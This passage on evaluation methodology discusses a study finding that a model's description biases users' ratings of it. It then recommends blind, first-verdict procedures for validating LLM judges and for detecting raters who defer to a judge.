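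Before using the model, people who expected a better one rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, and people who expected a worse one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not disappear. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it. Changes in people's opinion of the model were associated with whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but the quality of their work did not predict those changes.

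The paper's conclusion that people are still "rating the pitch, not the product" after using a model seems too strong. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.30, about the same as the human raters' correlation with each other. With scores this noisy, the study could miss a modest link between the quality of the work and people's opinions of the model. It's also unsurprising that people think better of a model they have just said exceeded their expectations.

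Morabito and colleagues extend their warning to public preference data such as Chatbot Arena's, but Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so the effect could influence votes there only if users recognise a model from its style or self-descriptions. The effect is a more serious concern when a company asks its own users to rate a named model just after announcing it. The researchers leave open whether a model's name also changes LLM judges' scores.

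### Hiding opinions and recording a first verdict

Raters who validate a judge should not see its verdict, other people's votes or the models' names before they choose. Researchers should remove the names from the page and also delete identifying phrases from both responses, since a response may begin by identifying the model that wrote it. They should keep any label that users of the product would see, and show it to the judge as well.

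If raters will get help, they should first record a verdict and their confidence in it, and the software should save both before displaying anything else. Only these first verdicts should count towards the judge's agreement rate and the human baseline. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before they saw AI advice reduced over-reliance. Recording a verdict first takes longer, though, and people may cling to their first answer, so the second verdict may understate how much good advice could help.

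Saving raters' answers from before and after they see the judge's verdict also shows whether they switched to right or wrong answers. Suppose raters first get 140 of 200 pairs right. After seeing the verdict, they correct 24 mistakes but abandon 12 right answers, so accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. A control group looks at the same pairs twice without seeing the verdict, corrects 10 mistakes and abandons 6 right answers, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. The verdict then accounts for about four points of the six-point gain, but it also doubles the number of right answers that raters abandon.

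Raters should see the evidence before any verdict, and a rater who can decide from the evidence doesn't need the verdict. If the researchers also want to test the verdict's effect, they should show it on pairs where the rater agreed with the judge as well as on pairs where they disagreed. Including a few deliberately wrong verdicts would show how often raters follow bad advice, and the same test would work on an LLM judge.

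An LLM judge should give its blind and informed verdicts in separate calls. Each saved verdict, human or model, should include a note of exactly what the evaluator had seen.

Many teams already have labels from people who reviewed a judge's suggestions. These may be good enough for training, but they can't be used to measure that judge's accuracy. The cheapest fix is to have new raters label a random sample of the pairs without seeing the suggestions. If the judge agrees with the reviewed labels much more often than with the new ones on the same pairs, the original reviewers were probably deferring to it, unless gold labels for those pairs show that the suggestions helped the reviewers correct their own mistakes.
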